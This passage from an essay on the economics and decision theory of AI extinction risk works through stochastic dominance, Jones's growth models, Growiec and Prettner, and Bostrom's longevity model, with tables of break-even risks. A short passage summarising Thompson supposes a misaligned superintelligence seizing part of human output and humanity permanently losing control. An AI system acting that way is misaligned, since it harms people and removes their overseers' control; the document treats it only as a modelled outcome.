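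The theorem shows that a suitable background exists, but not that anyone's real uncertainty has the right form, and some natural forms fail. A bell curve, however wide, never works for a gamble that can lose something. Far out on its left side, the probability falls faster and faster, so at low enough levels even a small possible loss lowers the chance of reaching that level more than any possible gain raises it. The background must also have no lowest possible value, because otherwise the gamble could bring the total below that value and doing nothing could not.

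Only a little of the probability has to be in thick tails. For an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10, Pomatto and colleagues construct a background risk that is about 99% bell curve, with a total standard deviation of $3,525. They consider this plausible for risks such as unemployment or changing house prices. If the whole distribution has thick tails, a standard deviation of about $85 is enough.

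Yet people often turn such bets down. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (2020) shows that at plausible levels of background risk, no theory of choice that respects dominance and takes the background into account can explain these refusals. Perhaps people judge each bet as though nothing else in their lives were uncertain. If so, a strong reluctance to take the AI gamble when it is considered by itself is weak evidence about what they would choose after thinking about the background.

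### A worked example

The simplest background that works is the Laplace distribution. Its density peaks sharply and falls by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) for every distance *b* from the peak in either direction. The scale *b* measures how uncertain the chooser is. Half the probability lies within 0.69*b* of the peak.

Put the peak at zero, and let *X* be the payoff of the gamble compared with doing nothing. At a level *x* far below zero, the chance that the background falls short is ½*e*<sup>*x*/*b*</sup>. If the gamble pays *v*, the total falls short only if the background is below *x* − *v*, and the chance of that is *e*<sup>−*v*/*b*</sup> times as high. Averaged over the possible payoffs, the gamble therefore multiplies the chance of falling short by the average of *e*<sup>−*X*/*b*</sup>. For the gamble to dominate, this multiplier can't be more than 1:

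E[*e*<sup>−*X*/*b*</sup>] ≤ 1.

The requirement is easier to meet at higher levels, so a gamble dominates doing nothing if and only if it passes this test.

In the AI gamble, catastrophe loses *L*, the whole value of the status quo, with probability *p*, and success gains *G* with probability 1 − *p*. The test becomes

*p* × *e*<sup>*L*/*b*</sup> + (1 − *p*) × *e*<sup>−*G*/*b*</sup> ≤ 1.

As the gain grows, the second term approaches zero, which leaves *p* ≤ *e*<sup>−*L*/*b*</sup>. The table gives the highest risk at which accepting the gamble dominates declining it.

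| Loss from catastrophe (*L*) | Success is 2 times as valuable as the status quo | 10 times | 100 times | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b*/100 | 49.8% | 89.5% | 98.4% | 99.0% |
| *b*/10 | 47.5% | 84.9% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| *b* | 26.9% | 36.8% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| 5*b* | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

In the top row, where the loss is small compared with the background uncertainty, the figures are close to the 50%, 90% and 99% that maximizing expected value allows. If the loss equals *b*, dominance alone justifies no more than a 37% risk, however large the prize. If the loss is five times *b*, the limit is 0.7%. Tarsney's general theorems give looser limits. With a loss of *b*/10 and a success twice as valuable as the status quo, the Sufficiency Theorem guarantees dominance only up to a 45% risk, while the exact limit is 47.5%.

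A chooser with this background has to accept these risks. At higher risks, taking the gamble is optional under stochastic dominance, until the risk is so high that declining becomes dominant. If the loss equals *b* and success is twice as valuable as the status quo, everyone must accept a risk below about 27% and refuse one above about 73%. Between those figures, the answer depends on the utility function. If the loss is only *b*/100, that range narrows to between 49.8% and 50.2%. With an unlimited prize, declining never becomes dominant.

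Someone with no background uncertainty and the utility function 1 − *e*<sup>−*x*/*b*</sup>, which has a ceiling of 1, would apply the same test, accepting a gamble exactly when the average of *e*<sup>−*X*/*b*</sup> was at most 1. The status quo already gives this person a share 1 − *e*<sup>−*L*/*b*</sup> of the maximum utility, and the highest acceptable risk equals the remaining share, *e*<sup>−*L*/*b*</sup>. The function 1.05 × (1 − 21<sup>−*x*</sup>), which kept the acceptable risk at about 4.8% however many other worlds existed, is a version of this function with *b* about a third of *L*.

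The match arises because an independent background, whether known or uncertain, doesn't change how exponential utility ranks the options, as long as expected utility is finite. A person whose exponential utility levels off more slowly than the background's left tail thins out accepts every gamble that passes the test. If the utility levels off faster, that tail makes every option infinitely bad, and expected utility can't rank them. The test therefore marks how cautious an exponential utility can be and still rank options under this much uncertainty.

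This means that a low ceiling on the total value of the universe may not keep the acceptable risk low. A utility function with both a ceiling and a floor always gives a well-defined answer, so it has to respect dominance. If *b* is ten times *L*, someone with such a function must accept a 90% risk of extinction for a large enough prize, even if they would have refused a 5% risk had they known exactly how much value the rest of the universe contained.

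### What would still be there after a catastrophe

Applying any of this to AI requires a background payoff that is independent of the gamble. By Tarsney's condition, it must not depend, even probabilistically, on which option the agent chooses or on how that option turns out. For a risk of extinction, the background payoff must therefore come from things that extinction would not affect.

Tarsney describes three possible sources of background uncertainty. The first is the past. Roughly 10<sup>11</sup> human beings have lived, along with more than 10<sup>21</sup> vertebrates, and nobody knows whether their lives were good or bad on average. The second is life in regions of the universe that nothing done on Earth can ever affect. Astronomers know of no upper limit on the size of the universe, and the number of inhabited planets is just as uncertain. The third is the outcome of all the other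 choices people will make, which is very uncertain in total if there are many such choices.

The first two would survive human extinction, but the third would not, because nobody would be left to make choices. Future choices can be background for a decision about funding a hospital, but in the AI gamble they are part of what could be lost.

The largest risk that dominance can require someone to accept depends on the ratio of the possible loss to *b*, and nobody knows either number. Tarsney estimates that the middle half of our uncertainty about the value in the universe spans at least about 10<sup>9</sup> lives, and perhaps far more. If the background is a Laplace distribution of that width, *b* is about 720 million lives. Losing the eight billion people now alive would then be a loss of about 11*b*, and dominance would not require anyone to accept a risk above one in 65,000, however large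 the prize. If *b* were a trillion lives, dominance would require accepting a 99% risk for a large enough prize. Counting future generations makes the loss larger, and Tarsney quotes Bostrom's estimate that a future civilization might support 10<sup>52</sup> lives. If that future were at stake, *b* would have to be of a similar size for dominance to require accepting a substantial risk.

The shape of the background matters as well. Tarsney argues that its tails must be thick, partly because even a slight belief in a thick-tailed hypothesis makes a person's overall uncertainty thick-tailed. That is correct, but thick tails are not enough for dominance to require accepting a gamble. Suppose, setting the past aside, that someone is 99% sure that no life exists elsewhere and assigns the remaining 1% to a vast universe whose total value is equally likely to be positive or negative. Declining the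 AI then gives a 99.5% chance that the total is at least that of the status quo. An AI gamble with a risk much above 0.5% gives a lower chance of this, so dominance doesn't require accepting it. If the person is only 50% sure that the rest of the universe is empty, the limit on the risk rises to about 33%.

Independence could also fail without any contact with distant civilizations. AI might be hard to control everywhere, in which case a catastrophe here would be evidence that many other civilizations had destroyed themselves too. Suppose the loss equals *b*, and the rest of the universe is worse by *b* on average if AI would destroy us than if it would succeed. With an unlimited prize, the highest risk that dominance can require us to accept then falls from 37% to about 18%.

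As with ancient Egypt, it seems odd that such remote facts should matter to a decision made on Earth. Tarsney defends the idea with a story about Methuselah, the only sentient being in the universe, who can have 100 happy years for certain or a 10% chance of 1,500. Either choice seems reasonable. Tarsney then adds a magic box that will give Methuselah a random number of further happy or unhappy years, drawn from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 10,000. With the box, the long shot gives him a better chance of reaching any given total, including 100 happy years. His original reason for playing safe no longer applies, because the safe option no longer guarantees him 100 happy years.

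The defence is convincing for Methuselah because he receives the contents of the box whatever he chooses. If losing the gamble killed him before he could open it, he would have no background to rely on. Someone who cares only about humanity's future has none either, because the past and distant civilizations don't count for them and extinction leaves a total of exactly zero. Accepting the AI can dominate refusing it only if accepting doesn't lower the chance of a future better than extinction, or the chance of exceeding any higher level of value. This holds however uncertain they are about life in other galaxies.

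Tarsney argues that even people with narrow concerns have plenty of background uncertainty. Someone who cares only about their own village can't be sure how well it will fare in other respects, and this uncertainty is usually large compared with what is at stake in one decision. That is plausible for most decisions, but not for one that might destroy the village. The argument works better for people who care about humanity's whole history, because their uncertainty about past welfare would remain even if humanity died out. Suppose they are uncertain about the average welfare of everyone who has ever lived, and the middle half of their estimates spans half a life per person. If their uncertainty has the Laplace shape, *b* is about 36 billion lives. For a large enough prize, they would then have to accept a risk of up to about 80% that everyone now alive will die, if those eight billion lives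 were all that was at stake. Few people would think that uncertainty about past welfare could support such a conclusion. Anyone who wants to avoid it has to deny that past and future welfare add up, or claim to know more about the past.

### Objections to using dominance alone

Tarsney goes further and proposes dominance as a complete theory of rational choice, in which an option is permissible exactly when no other option dominates it. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it absurd to leave choices undefined whenever neither option dominates. Without background uncertainty, the theory would let a person pass up saving 1,000 lives for certain in favour of a 1% chance of saving 1,001. Tarsney accepts this, but replies that real people always have enough of it to rule such choices out. For a risk of extinction, only people whose concerns extend beyond humanity's future can give that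 reply. For everyone else, the theory permits both an added risk of one in a billion and one of 90%.

The theory also requires very little consistency between choices. Expected utility theory requires a person to use the same utility function for every gamble, but the dominance test applies to each choice separately. A company could refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe for an enormous benefit one week and accept a 20% risk for a small benefit the next without violating the theory, as long as no alternative dominated either choice. Tarsney's later permissivism allows different people to have different attitudes to risk, which is easier to defend than letting one person's attitude change from week to week.

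If the background uncertainty is large enough, dominance can instead seem too strict. Suppose a donor can either save 100 lives for certain or reduce the risk of extinction by one in a billion, and avoiding extinction might make 10<sup>52</sup> future lives possible. If the middle half of the donor's background uncertainty spans much more than 10<sup>11</sup> lives, the second option probably dominates, although many people would regard it as a wild long shot. Tarsney replies that the arguments for dominance are far stronger than anyone's intuitions about such gambles, so we should treat the result as a discovery. But the result also assumes that values add up across the universe and that the background is independent, and those assumptions are much easier to doubt than dominance itself.

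A few philosophers reject dominance in special cases. The principle assumes that only the possible outcomes and their probabilities matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* lists this assumption among the axioms that people may want to give up when some goods resist comparison. Suppose someone can't rank a painting against a holiday, even when one of them comes with an extra dollar. One option gives them the painting on heads and the holiday on tails. The other gives them the holiday plus a dollar on heads and the painting plus a dollar on tails. The second option dominates because it offers the same chances of slightly better prizes. But whichever way the coin lands, they can't say that the second option's prize is better than the first's, and some philosophers conclude that they may choose either. Tarsney answers that it shouldn't matter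 which prizes are paired with the same side of the coin.

Sempere would keep dominance as a backup for cases where expected values fail, and there may be many of these. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson argues that our evidence plausibly supports such extreme uncertainty about the total value of humanity's future that its expected value is undefined. A theory that relied on expected value alone could not then rank any real option above another. Dominance can sometimes still do so. In one of Tarsney's examples, the world has a 45% chance of being infinitely good and a 45% chance of being infinitely bad, whatever anyone does. In the remaining 10% of cases, one option yields a value of 10 and the other 11. Neither has an expected value, but the second dominates. But if an AI made infinitely good and infinitely bad futures both more likely, neither accepting nor declining it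 would dominate.

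## Economic growth against extinction risk: the Jones model

Dominance doesn't settle most gambles that risk extinction, so anyone who wants a definite limit on the risk has to choose a utility function. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, fits one to evidence of how much money people will give up to lower their risk of dying. The journal version is *The AI Dilemma* (2024).

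A typical American estimate values the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption. As a formula, this multiple is

*v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*) × *c*),

where *u*(*c*) is the utility of a year lived at consumption *c*, *u*′(*c*) is the utility of one more dollar, and death has a utility of 0. Dividing by *u*′(*c*) converts utility into dollars, and dividing by *c* converts dollars into years of consumption.

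Jones uses the CRRA curve, on which a higher γ means faster diminishing returns, and adds a constant *ū* so that life is better than death. If today's consumption is set to 1, a *v* of 6 makes *ū* equal to 6 for logarithmic utility, 7 for γ = 2 and 6.5 for γ = 3. Present utility is 6 in all three cases. When γ is above 1, *ū* is the upper limit on utility, so the average American is already at 86% of that limit if γ is 2, and 92% if γ is 3.

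### How long to run the AI

In the simpler of the paper's two models, society can switch on an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a fixed risk of extinction for each year it runs. Society chooses in advance how many years to run the AI and takes the whole risk at once. If it survives, everyone enjoys the higher consumption for ever.

One more year of AI adds growth worth *g* years of consumption, where *g* is the growth rate. It costs δ × *v*(*c*), where δ is the annual risk. Society should therefore keep the AI running until

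*v*(*c*) = *g*/δ.

In the Jones model, with 10% growth and a 1% annual extinction risk, society should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. Society always reaches that point eventually, because each extra dollar matters less as people get richer, so a year of life becomes worth more dollars. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls.

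| γ | Years of use | Consumption afterwards (today = 1) | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2%, society should never switch the AI on, whichever of these curves is right. The first year of growth is worth 10% of a year's consumption, while a 2% risk of losing something worth six years' consumption is an expected loss of 12%. This comparison doesn't depend on γ, so the AI is worth starting only if the annual risk is below a sixth of the growth rate, or about 1.7%. Jones calls the 1% and 2% figures "completely made up", but they show how abruptly the answer can change. With logarithmic utility, society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction if the annual risk is 1%, but should not use the AI at all if it is 2%.

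Society would choose to stop at a 33% extinction risk, but it would accept more if it couldn't choose when to stop. A 55-fold rise in consumption takes logarithmic utility from 6 to 10, which gives a break-even risk of 40%. If society had to choose between no AI and 94 years of it, it would accept a 61% risk in return for consumption about 12,000 times today's.

The model also assumes that living standards never rise without AI. If consumption instead grows by 2% a year without AI, and society discounts the future at 2%, the best stopping point with logarithmic utility moves from 40 years to 30, at a total risk of 26%. With γ at 2 or 3, society should never start, because ordinary growth would soon provide most of what the AI offers.

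### Faster growth for ever, at a single risk

In the fuller model, consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and by 10% a year for ever with it, but adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction. Jones also considers a singularity, which here means that consumption becomes infinite immediately. He discounts future years at a rate *r*, which equals impatience plus the death rate minus the birth rate. He sets *r* at 2%, including a death rate of 1%, and also tries halving the death rate.

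| Break-even risk | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

If γ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, and infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that unappealing. If γ is 2, infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1%, hardly more than 10% growth does. The formula for a singularity that leaves death rates alone is

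break-even risk = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)*v*) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)*g*<sub>0</sub>/*r*),

where *g*<sub>0</sub> is growth without AI. With γ at 2, this is 1/7 × 1/2. The ceiling is 7 and present utility is 6, so if living standards would otherwise stand still, infinite consumption would add one unit out of seven, and the break-even risk would be 1/7, or 14%. This is the highest acceptable risk from the simple three-outcome gamble, 1 − 1/*M*.

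Ordinary growth accounts for the other factor. Growth of 2% a year shrinks the distance to the ceiling by 2% a year, so with 2% discounting, the average distance over the whole future is half of today's. The status quo is therefore worth 6.5 on average instead of 6, and a singularity adds only 0.5 out of 7. Growth of 10% raises the average to 6.83, so jumping straight to infinite consumption adds little more.

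### When AI also lengthens lives

Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With γ at 2, this raises the break-even risk for 10% growth from 4.9% to 29%. In the model, a person's 150th year adds as much as their 50th, so longer life has no diminishing returns. A constant stream of utility is worth 1/*r* times its annual amount. Halving the death rate lowers *r* from 2% to 1.5%, which raises the multiple from 50 to about 67. That would justify a 25% risk even if AI added nothing to growth.

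But this calculation holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. If births fell by as much as deaths, *r* would stay at 2% and the break-even risk would return to 4.9%, because the model adds up years of life regardless of who lives them. The 29% figure therefore requires either that longer lives mean more people or that only people already alive count. With an impatience of 1% a year, the second assumption gives exactly the same figures. Bostrom's longevity model starts from that assumption.

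Giving the future more weight lowers the break-even risk for a singularity if AI doesn't affect death rates, but raises it if AI also halves them. Jones lowers *r* from 2% to 0.55%. With death rates unchanged, the break-even risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ at 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% with γ at 3, because more of what society stands to lose lies in the distant future, when ordinary growth would have made people rich anyway. As *r* approaches zero, so does the break-even risk. If AI also halves the death rate, the break-even risk rises to 91% for both values of γ, because *r* falls further, to 0.05%, and the future with AI becomes about 11 times as valuable as the one without it.

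Jones denies that this depends on endless population growth. In his alternative example, annual births stay constant, lifespans double, and the population settles at twice its former size. With no discounting, a utilitarian would accept a 50% risk. That is still enormous, but it suggests that much of the 91% comes from endless population growth.

The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, lets AI change population growth directly. If AI doubles the growth rate from 1% to 2% a year, the acceptable risk is 52%, compared with 30% in the original model. The acceptable risk rises linearly with the growth rate, so a slightly faster increase would justify certain extinction. It falls to 8% if a CRRA utility function with a ceiling is applied to population as well as consumption. Another version, with logarithmic utility for population, gives 36%, but it sets the starting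 population to 1, which has a logarithm of zero, so the people alive today start with no weight.

Like Häggström, harsimony warns against accepting a break-even risk more than once. Accepting a 30% risk three times would leave a 34% chance of survival.

### Rich and poor

The value of a year of life, *v*, depends on income, so people with the same attitude to risk can disagree about AI. When γ is 2, *v* is 7*c* − 1, where *c* is consumption relative to the American average.

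| Consumption (US average = 1) | A year of life, in years of own consumption | Break-even risk for a singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 14% |
| 1 | 6 | 7.1% |
| 2 | 13 | 3.6% |
| 4 | 27 | 1.8% |

In the simpler model, with a 1% annual risk, everyone with this curve wants to stop the AI at the same standard of living, 57% above the present American average. Someone at half the average would run the AI for more than 11 years to get there, accepting a total risk of 11%. Someone at twice the average is already past that point and would never switch it on. Because the same catastrophe would kill them both, they can't each choose their own level of risk.

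In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), published by SIEPR, the Stanford institute where he is a senior fellow, Jones worries that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. Judging by the table, their wealth should make them more cautious. If they do tolerate more risk, they must have a lower γ or want something from AI other than consumption.

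### How far the curve can be trusted

Much of the answer depends on γ, which economists estimate from choices about work, saving and ordinary financial risk. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider values from 0.7 to 2 and prefer 1.5. At that value, the break-even risk in Jones's fuller model would be about 10% for fast growth and 17% for a singularity. Growiec and Prettner also point out that CRRA uses γ to describe both how willing people are to move consumption between years and how willing they are to gamble. It isn't obvious that either is a good guide to gambling with everyone's survival.

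Even a perfect estimate of γ would describe only choices made at familiar levels of wealth, and the ceiling on utility comes from extending the curve far beyond them. If the curve instead follows γ = 2 up to ten times today's average consumption and then continues as a logarithm, with no kink at the join, the break-even risk for 10% growth rises only from 4.9% to 8.3%. But the risk worth taking for infinite consumption rises from 7.1% to anything short of 100%, because the new curve has no ceiling. No society has ever been rich enough to show which curve is right, so the figures for 10% growth are much more trustworthy than those for a singularity.

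The curve also gives plainly false results at low levels of consumption. With γ at 2, utility falls to zero at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. With γ at 3, it does so at about $11,000. Below those levels, the curve implies that life is worse than death. Jones notes that American living standards are around 50 times those of the least developed countries. With γ at 2, a year of life at a fiftieth of the American level would have a utility of −43, about seven times as bad as an American year is good. Logarithmic utility doesn't have the same problem, since it reaches zero only at about $100 a year, but it would justify a one-in-three chance of extinction.

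Growiec and Prettner avoid the problem by setting utility to zero at subsistence. Their planner discounts at 3% a year and chooses between growth of 1.75% a year without AI and 30% with it, but a misaligned AI might kill everyone immediately. With logarithmic utility, the planner accepts a risk of up to 45%. The limit falls to 0.28% with γ at 1.5, and to about 0.001% with γ at 2. If extinction is certain but delayed, the planner with γ at 1.5 adopts AI only if humanity would last at least 196 years after the AI takes over.

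The 0.28% is far below anything in Jones's tables because Growiec and Prettner's figures imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence. When γ is 1.5, utility at that level is already within half a percent of its ceiling, and a year of life is worth about 430 years' consumption. Hardly anyone behaves as though a year of life were worth that much. If it is worth six years' consumption instead, the same growth rates and γ give a break-even risk of about 16%.

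Once γ is much above 1, the CRRA curve can't both match what people pay for safety and make every life above subsistence worth living. Matching what people pay implies that many poor people would be better off dead, while making all those lives worth living implies that people value safety dozens of times more than they do. The published limits of 0.28%, 2% and 5% all depend on which of these errors the modeller accepts.

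Some newer models have no curvature. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rivals racing to build advanced AI. In its model, a planner acting for both should deploy the AI once its value exceeds the odds of catastrophe times the rivals' combined loss from it, plus an allowance for the investment. Since the benefit has no upper limit, a large enough one again justifies any risk short of certainty.

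### One extinction or eight billion deaths

Population size doesn't affect Jones's results, as long as AI doesn't change it, so 100 people would accept the same risk to themselves as eight billion would. Each person gains the same amount if all goes well and loses the same amount if it doesn't, so the number of people multiplies both the gains and the losses and cancels out when they are compared.

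This follows from adding up individual utilities, which also makes a 10% chance that everyone dies as bad as the certain death of a random 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people see these differently and their view could lead to lower limits.

If extinction is twice as bad as the loss of the lives it ends, the break-even risk for 10% growth with γ at 2 falls from 4.9% to 2.5%. If it is ten times as bad, the break-even risk falls to 0.5%. Even with halved death rates, treating extinction as ten times as bad would lower the break-even risk from 29% to about 4%.

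Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, give one reason to treat individual deaths and extinction differently, which is that births can make up for individual deaths but nothing can make up for extinction. A purely selfish person discounts the future by roughly the sum of their own annual risk of death and the annual risk of extinction. Someone who cares equally about all the members of a family line, in which births replace deaths, discounts only for extinction. A cure for cancer can therefore offset a higher risk of extinction for the selfish person, but not for the person who cares about the family line, unless it also makes the family larger.

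They also conclude that people who come to believe extinction is more likely will discount the future more heavily, which weakens their incentive to protect it. At a constant extinction risk of 1% a year, a steady stream of utility is worth about 100 times its annual amount, and at 2% only about 50 times. This is correct for a risk that will continue whatever people do. But it doesn't follow that people should spend less on a danger they can remove, since eliminating a one-time risk of 10% saves ten times as much as eliminating one of 1%.

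Jones's gamble also has no outcome between success and extinction. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) argues that a misaligned superintelligence might take part of what humans produce and leave them alive to produce more. In Thompson's model, the worst outcome occurs only if humans can't punish the AI or escape to a rival one, and the AI has no interest in the long term. Suppose such an AI halved everyone's consumption for ever. With γ at 2, utility would fall from 6 to 5 instead of to 0. If living standards would otherwise stand still, the prospect of infinite consumption would justify up to a 50% risk of this outcome, compared with 14% when failure means extinction. But a model that measures only consumption understates the harm, because it leaves out what people lose when they permanently lose control of their future.

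### Paying to make AI safer

A break-even risk applies to a choice between accepting the gamble as it is and refusing it permanently. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones instead assumes that AI is coming and asks how much society should spend to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than America's annual output per person of about $85,000.

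The best amount to spend also depends on how much spending reduces the risk. In the baseline case, there is a 1% risk of extinction in ten years' time, and spending could eliminate at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of this avoidable risk. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This result counts only people now alive, and adding one future generation of the same size raises the best spending rate to 29.5% of GDP.

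Nobody knows how effective such spending would be, so Jones ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. They draw effectiveness evenly from a range of 0 to 99%, which reflects ignorance rather than an estimate. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in a third of them, typically because the risk was very small or money could do little about it. For comparison, the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality rate was about 0.3%.

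A 1% risk is well below the 4.9% that is acceptable in the growth model when γ is 2, but reducing it by a third is still worth nearly a sixth of GDP. A risk can therefore be worth taking if the only alternative is no AI, and still be far too high if money or time could lower it.

The spending model also uses a lower value of life, because it uses a higher figure for average consumption. It values a 40-year-old's remaining 40 years at 180 years' consumption, or about 4.5 years' consumption for each year of life. With this value, the break-even risk for permanent 10% growth rises only from 4.9% to about 6.3%. But in the simpler model, the AI becomes worth starting at any annual risk below 2.2%, so a society that had refused a 2% risk would accept it.

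Waiting is another way to reduce the risk, and in the growth model the loss from waiting is often small. Suppose the one-time risk is 3% and a year's delay would give researchers time to lower it. With γ at 2 and an AI that offers 10% growth, the delay is worthwhile if it brings the risk below about 2.86%. With logarithmic utility, a year of lost growth matters more, so the risk has to fall below about 2.3%. If γ is 2 but the AI would also halve death rates, the threshold is 2.4%, because people die during the delay.

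*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models what a delay could achieve. An AI company divides its computing power between serving customers, making its models more capable and making them safer. In a scenario built on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, developing at full speed for 18 months carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. The company can instead put all its computing power into safety first, then follow the full-speed path up to a year late. Its computing power quadruples in that year, so it can follow the path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. If safety research is just productive enough for the plan to work, this lowers the risk to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years' services.

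The same group has suggested capping each company's risk at, for example, 1% a month, or about 12% a year. Under Jones's simpler model, with a year of life worth six years' consumption, that risk would be justified only if AI raised consumption by more than 70% a year.

Gan reports risk and the value of services separately and doesn't say whether an 8% risk is acceptable. In Jones's fuller model with γ at 2, that risk is too high if the only benefit of AI is 10% growth, or even infinite consumption, but well within the limit if AI also doubles life expectancy.

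## Longer lives as the reward: Bostrom's model and its critics

In Jones's growth model, doubling life expectancy raised the break-even risk far more than faster economic growth did. Bostrom treats longer life as the main reward in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (working paper, February 2026). He thinks a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could cure every disease and restore the old to youthful health.

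Bostrom takes a person-affecting perspective, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal perspective would also count future generations, whose existence depends on what people do now, but he leaves that analysis for later work. The restriction matters a great deal because it limits the loss from extinction to the years that existing people would otherwise have had. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a century if nothing changes.

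### Forty years against 1,400

Global life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, he assumes that everyone's risk of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, and stays there. Someone with a constant annual risk of 0.07% lives for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. Launching the AI at once kills everyone with probability *p* and otherwise gives them 1,400 years, so it raises life expectancy when

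(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40, or *p* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

This is the break-even formula with *B* at 35, which assumes that utility is proportional to years of life.

Nobody knows whether such lifespans are possible. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) gives Bostrom's estimate as 1,200 to 1,400 years and notes that it is hypothetical and unsupported by clinical evidence. But the cut-off doesn't depend much on the exact figure. A life expectancy of 400 years would still put the cut-off at 90%, and one of 60 years, a gain of only 20, would put it at 33%.

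When an online critic wrote that the model treats a 97% risk as acceptable, Bostrom replied that this was misleading. The model shows only that life expectancy rises if the risk is below that level, and it leaves out diminishing returns to extra years, among other things.

### Diminishing returns to years of life

Bostrom points out that few people would toss a coin that doubles their remaining lifespan on heads and kills them immediately on tails. He represents this reluctance with a CRRA curve, applied to years of life instead of consumption, and sets γ at 0.26, a typical value in health economics. The utility of *x* years is then proportional to *x*<sup>0.74</sup>. Doubling the years multiplies utility by 1.67 however long the life already is, so utility has no ceiling.

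Bostrom uses this curve only in versions of the model that also discount the future and let the chooser wait. Applied to the plain go/no-go choice, it gives a cut-off of 1 − (40/1,400)<sup>0.74</sup>, or about 93%. That figure and the others in this table, which extend the same calculation, are not in his paper.

| γ, applied to remaining years | Cut-off if success means 1,400 years | Cut-off if it means 100,000 years |
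|---|---|---|
| 0 (no diminishing returns) | 97% | 99.96% |
| 0.26 | 93% | 99.7% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 98% |
| 0.9 | 30% | 54% |
| 1 or more | 0% | 0% |

As long as γ is below 1, a long enough life justifies any risk short of certain death. A γ of 0.26 also implies only very mild caution. Someone with that curve would refuse the coin toss but accept a 40% chance of dying immediately for a 60% chance of doubling their remaining years. I doubt many people would accept that second gamble.

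The apparent extreme prudence in the last row comes from the choice of formula. When γ is 1 or more, the CRRA utility of zero years is minus infinity, so no finite benefit can make up for even the slightest chance of immediate death. A person with this utility function could not accept even the risk of crossing a road. Jones could use a γ of 2 without this problem because he applied it to yearly consumption and set the utility of death separately.

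Counting years from birth instead of from today also avoids a limit of zero. For someone aged 33 who expects to live to 73, applying a γ of 2 to total lifespan gives dying now a utility of −1/33, the status quo −1/73, and endless life 0. The highest acceptable risk is then 33/73, or 45%. The same γ gives a limit of zero or 45% depending on whether the years already lived count, so a γ estimated for one quantity can't simply be applied to another.

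### Discounting as a ceiling

Bostrom also considers people who care less about a year of life the later it comes. This pure time preference is separate from the risk of dying before that year, which the death rate already covers. At a discount rate of 3%, even an endless life is worth only about 33 of today's years (1/0.03). Discounting therefore caps the value of a longer life, even though each year counts in full when it arrives.

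If *m* is the yearly death rate and ρ (rho) the discount rate, a life is worth 1/(*m* + ρ) years at today's value. At a 3% discount rate, the present expectation of 40 years is worth 18.2 years, and an expectation of 1,400 years is worth 32.6. The go/no-go cut-off is then 1 − 18.2/32.6, or 44%. Endless life raises it only to 45%, because the present expectation is already worth 55% of the maximum, 1/ρ.

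A better life can still raise the cut-off. If each year after a successful launch is *k* times as good as a year now, the 32.6 becomes 32.6*k*. Bostrom reports discounted results only for choices about when to launch, so these go/no-go figures are again new calculations from his assumptions.

| Discount rate | 1,400 years | Endless life | 1,400 years, twice as good | 1,400 years, ten times as good |
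|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 100% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 1.5% | 61% | 62.5% | 80% | 96% |
| 3% | 44% | 45% | 72% | 94% |
| 5% | 32% | 33% | 66% | 93% |

At 3%, doubling the quality of life raises the cut-off from 44% to 72%, whereas making life endless raises it by about one percentage point. If quality can rise without limit, the cut-off again approaches 100%, so a firm limit on the risk requires a ceiling on quality as well. Adding Bostrom's γ of 0.26 lowers the 44% to 35% and the 72% to 61%, but a good enough life still justifies any risk below 100%.

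Bostrom also checks his results with an exponential utility function, which is bounded. With the curvature he picks and 3% discounting, the highest AI risk worth accepting can't exceed 93%, however long or good life becomes. That ceiling is still far too high to rule out most of the gambles that worry people.

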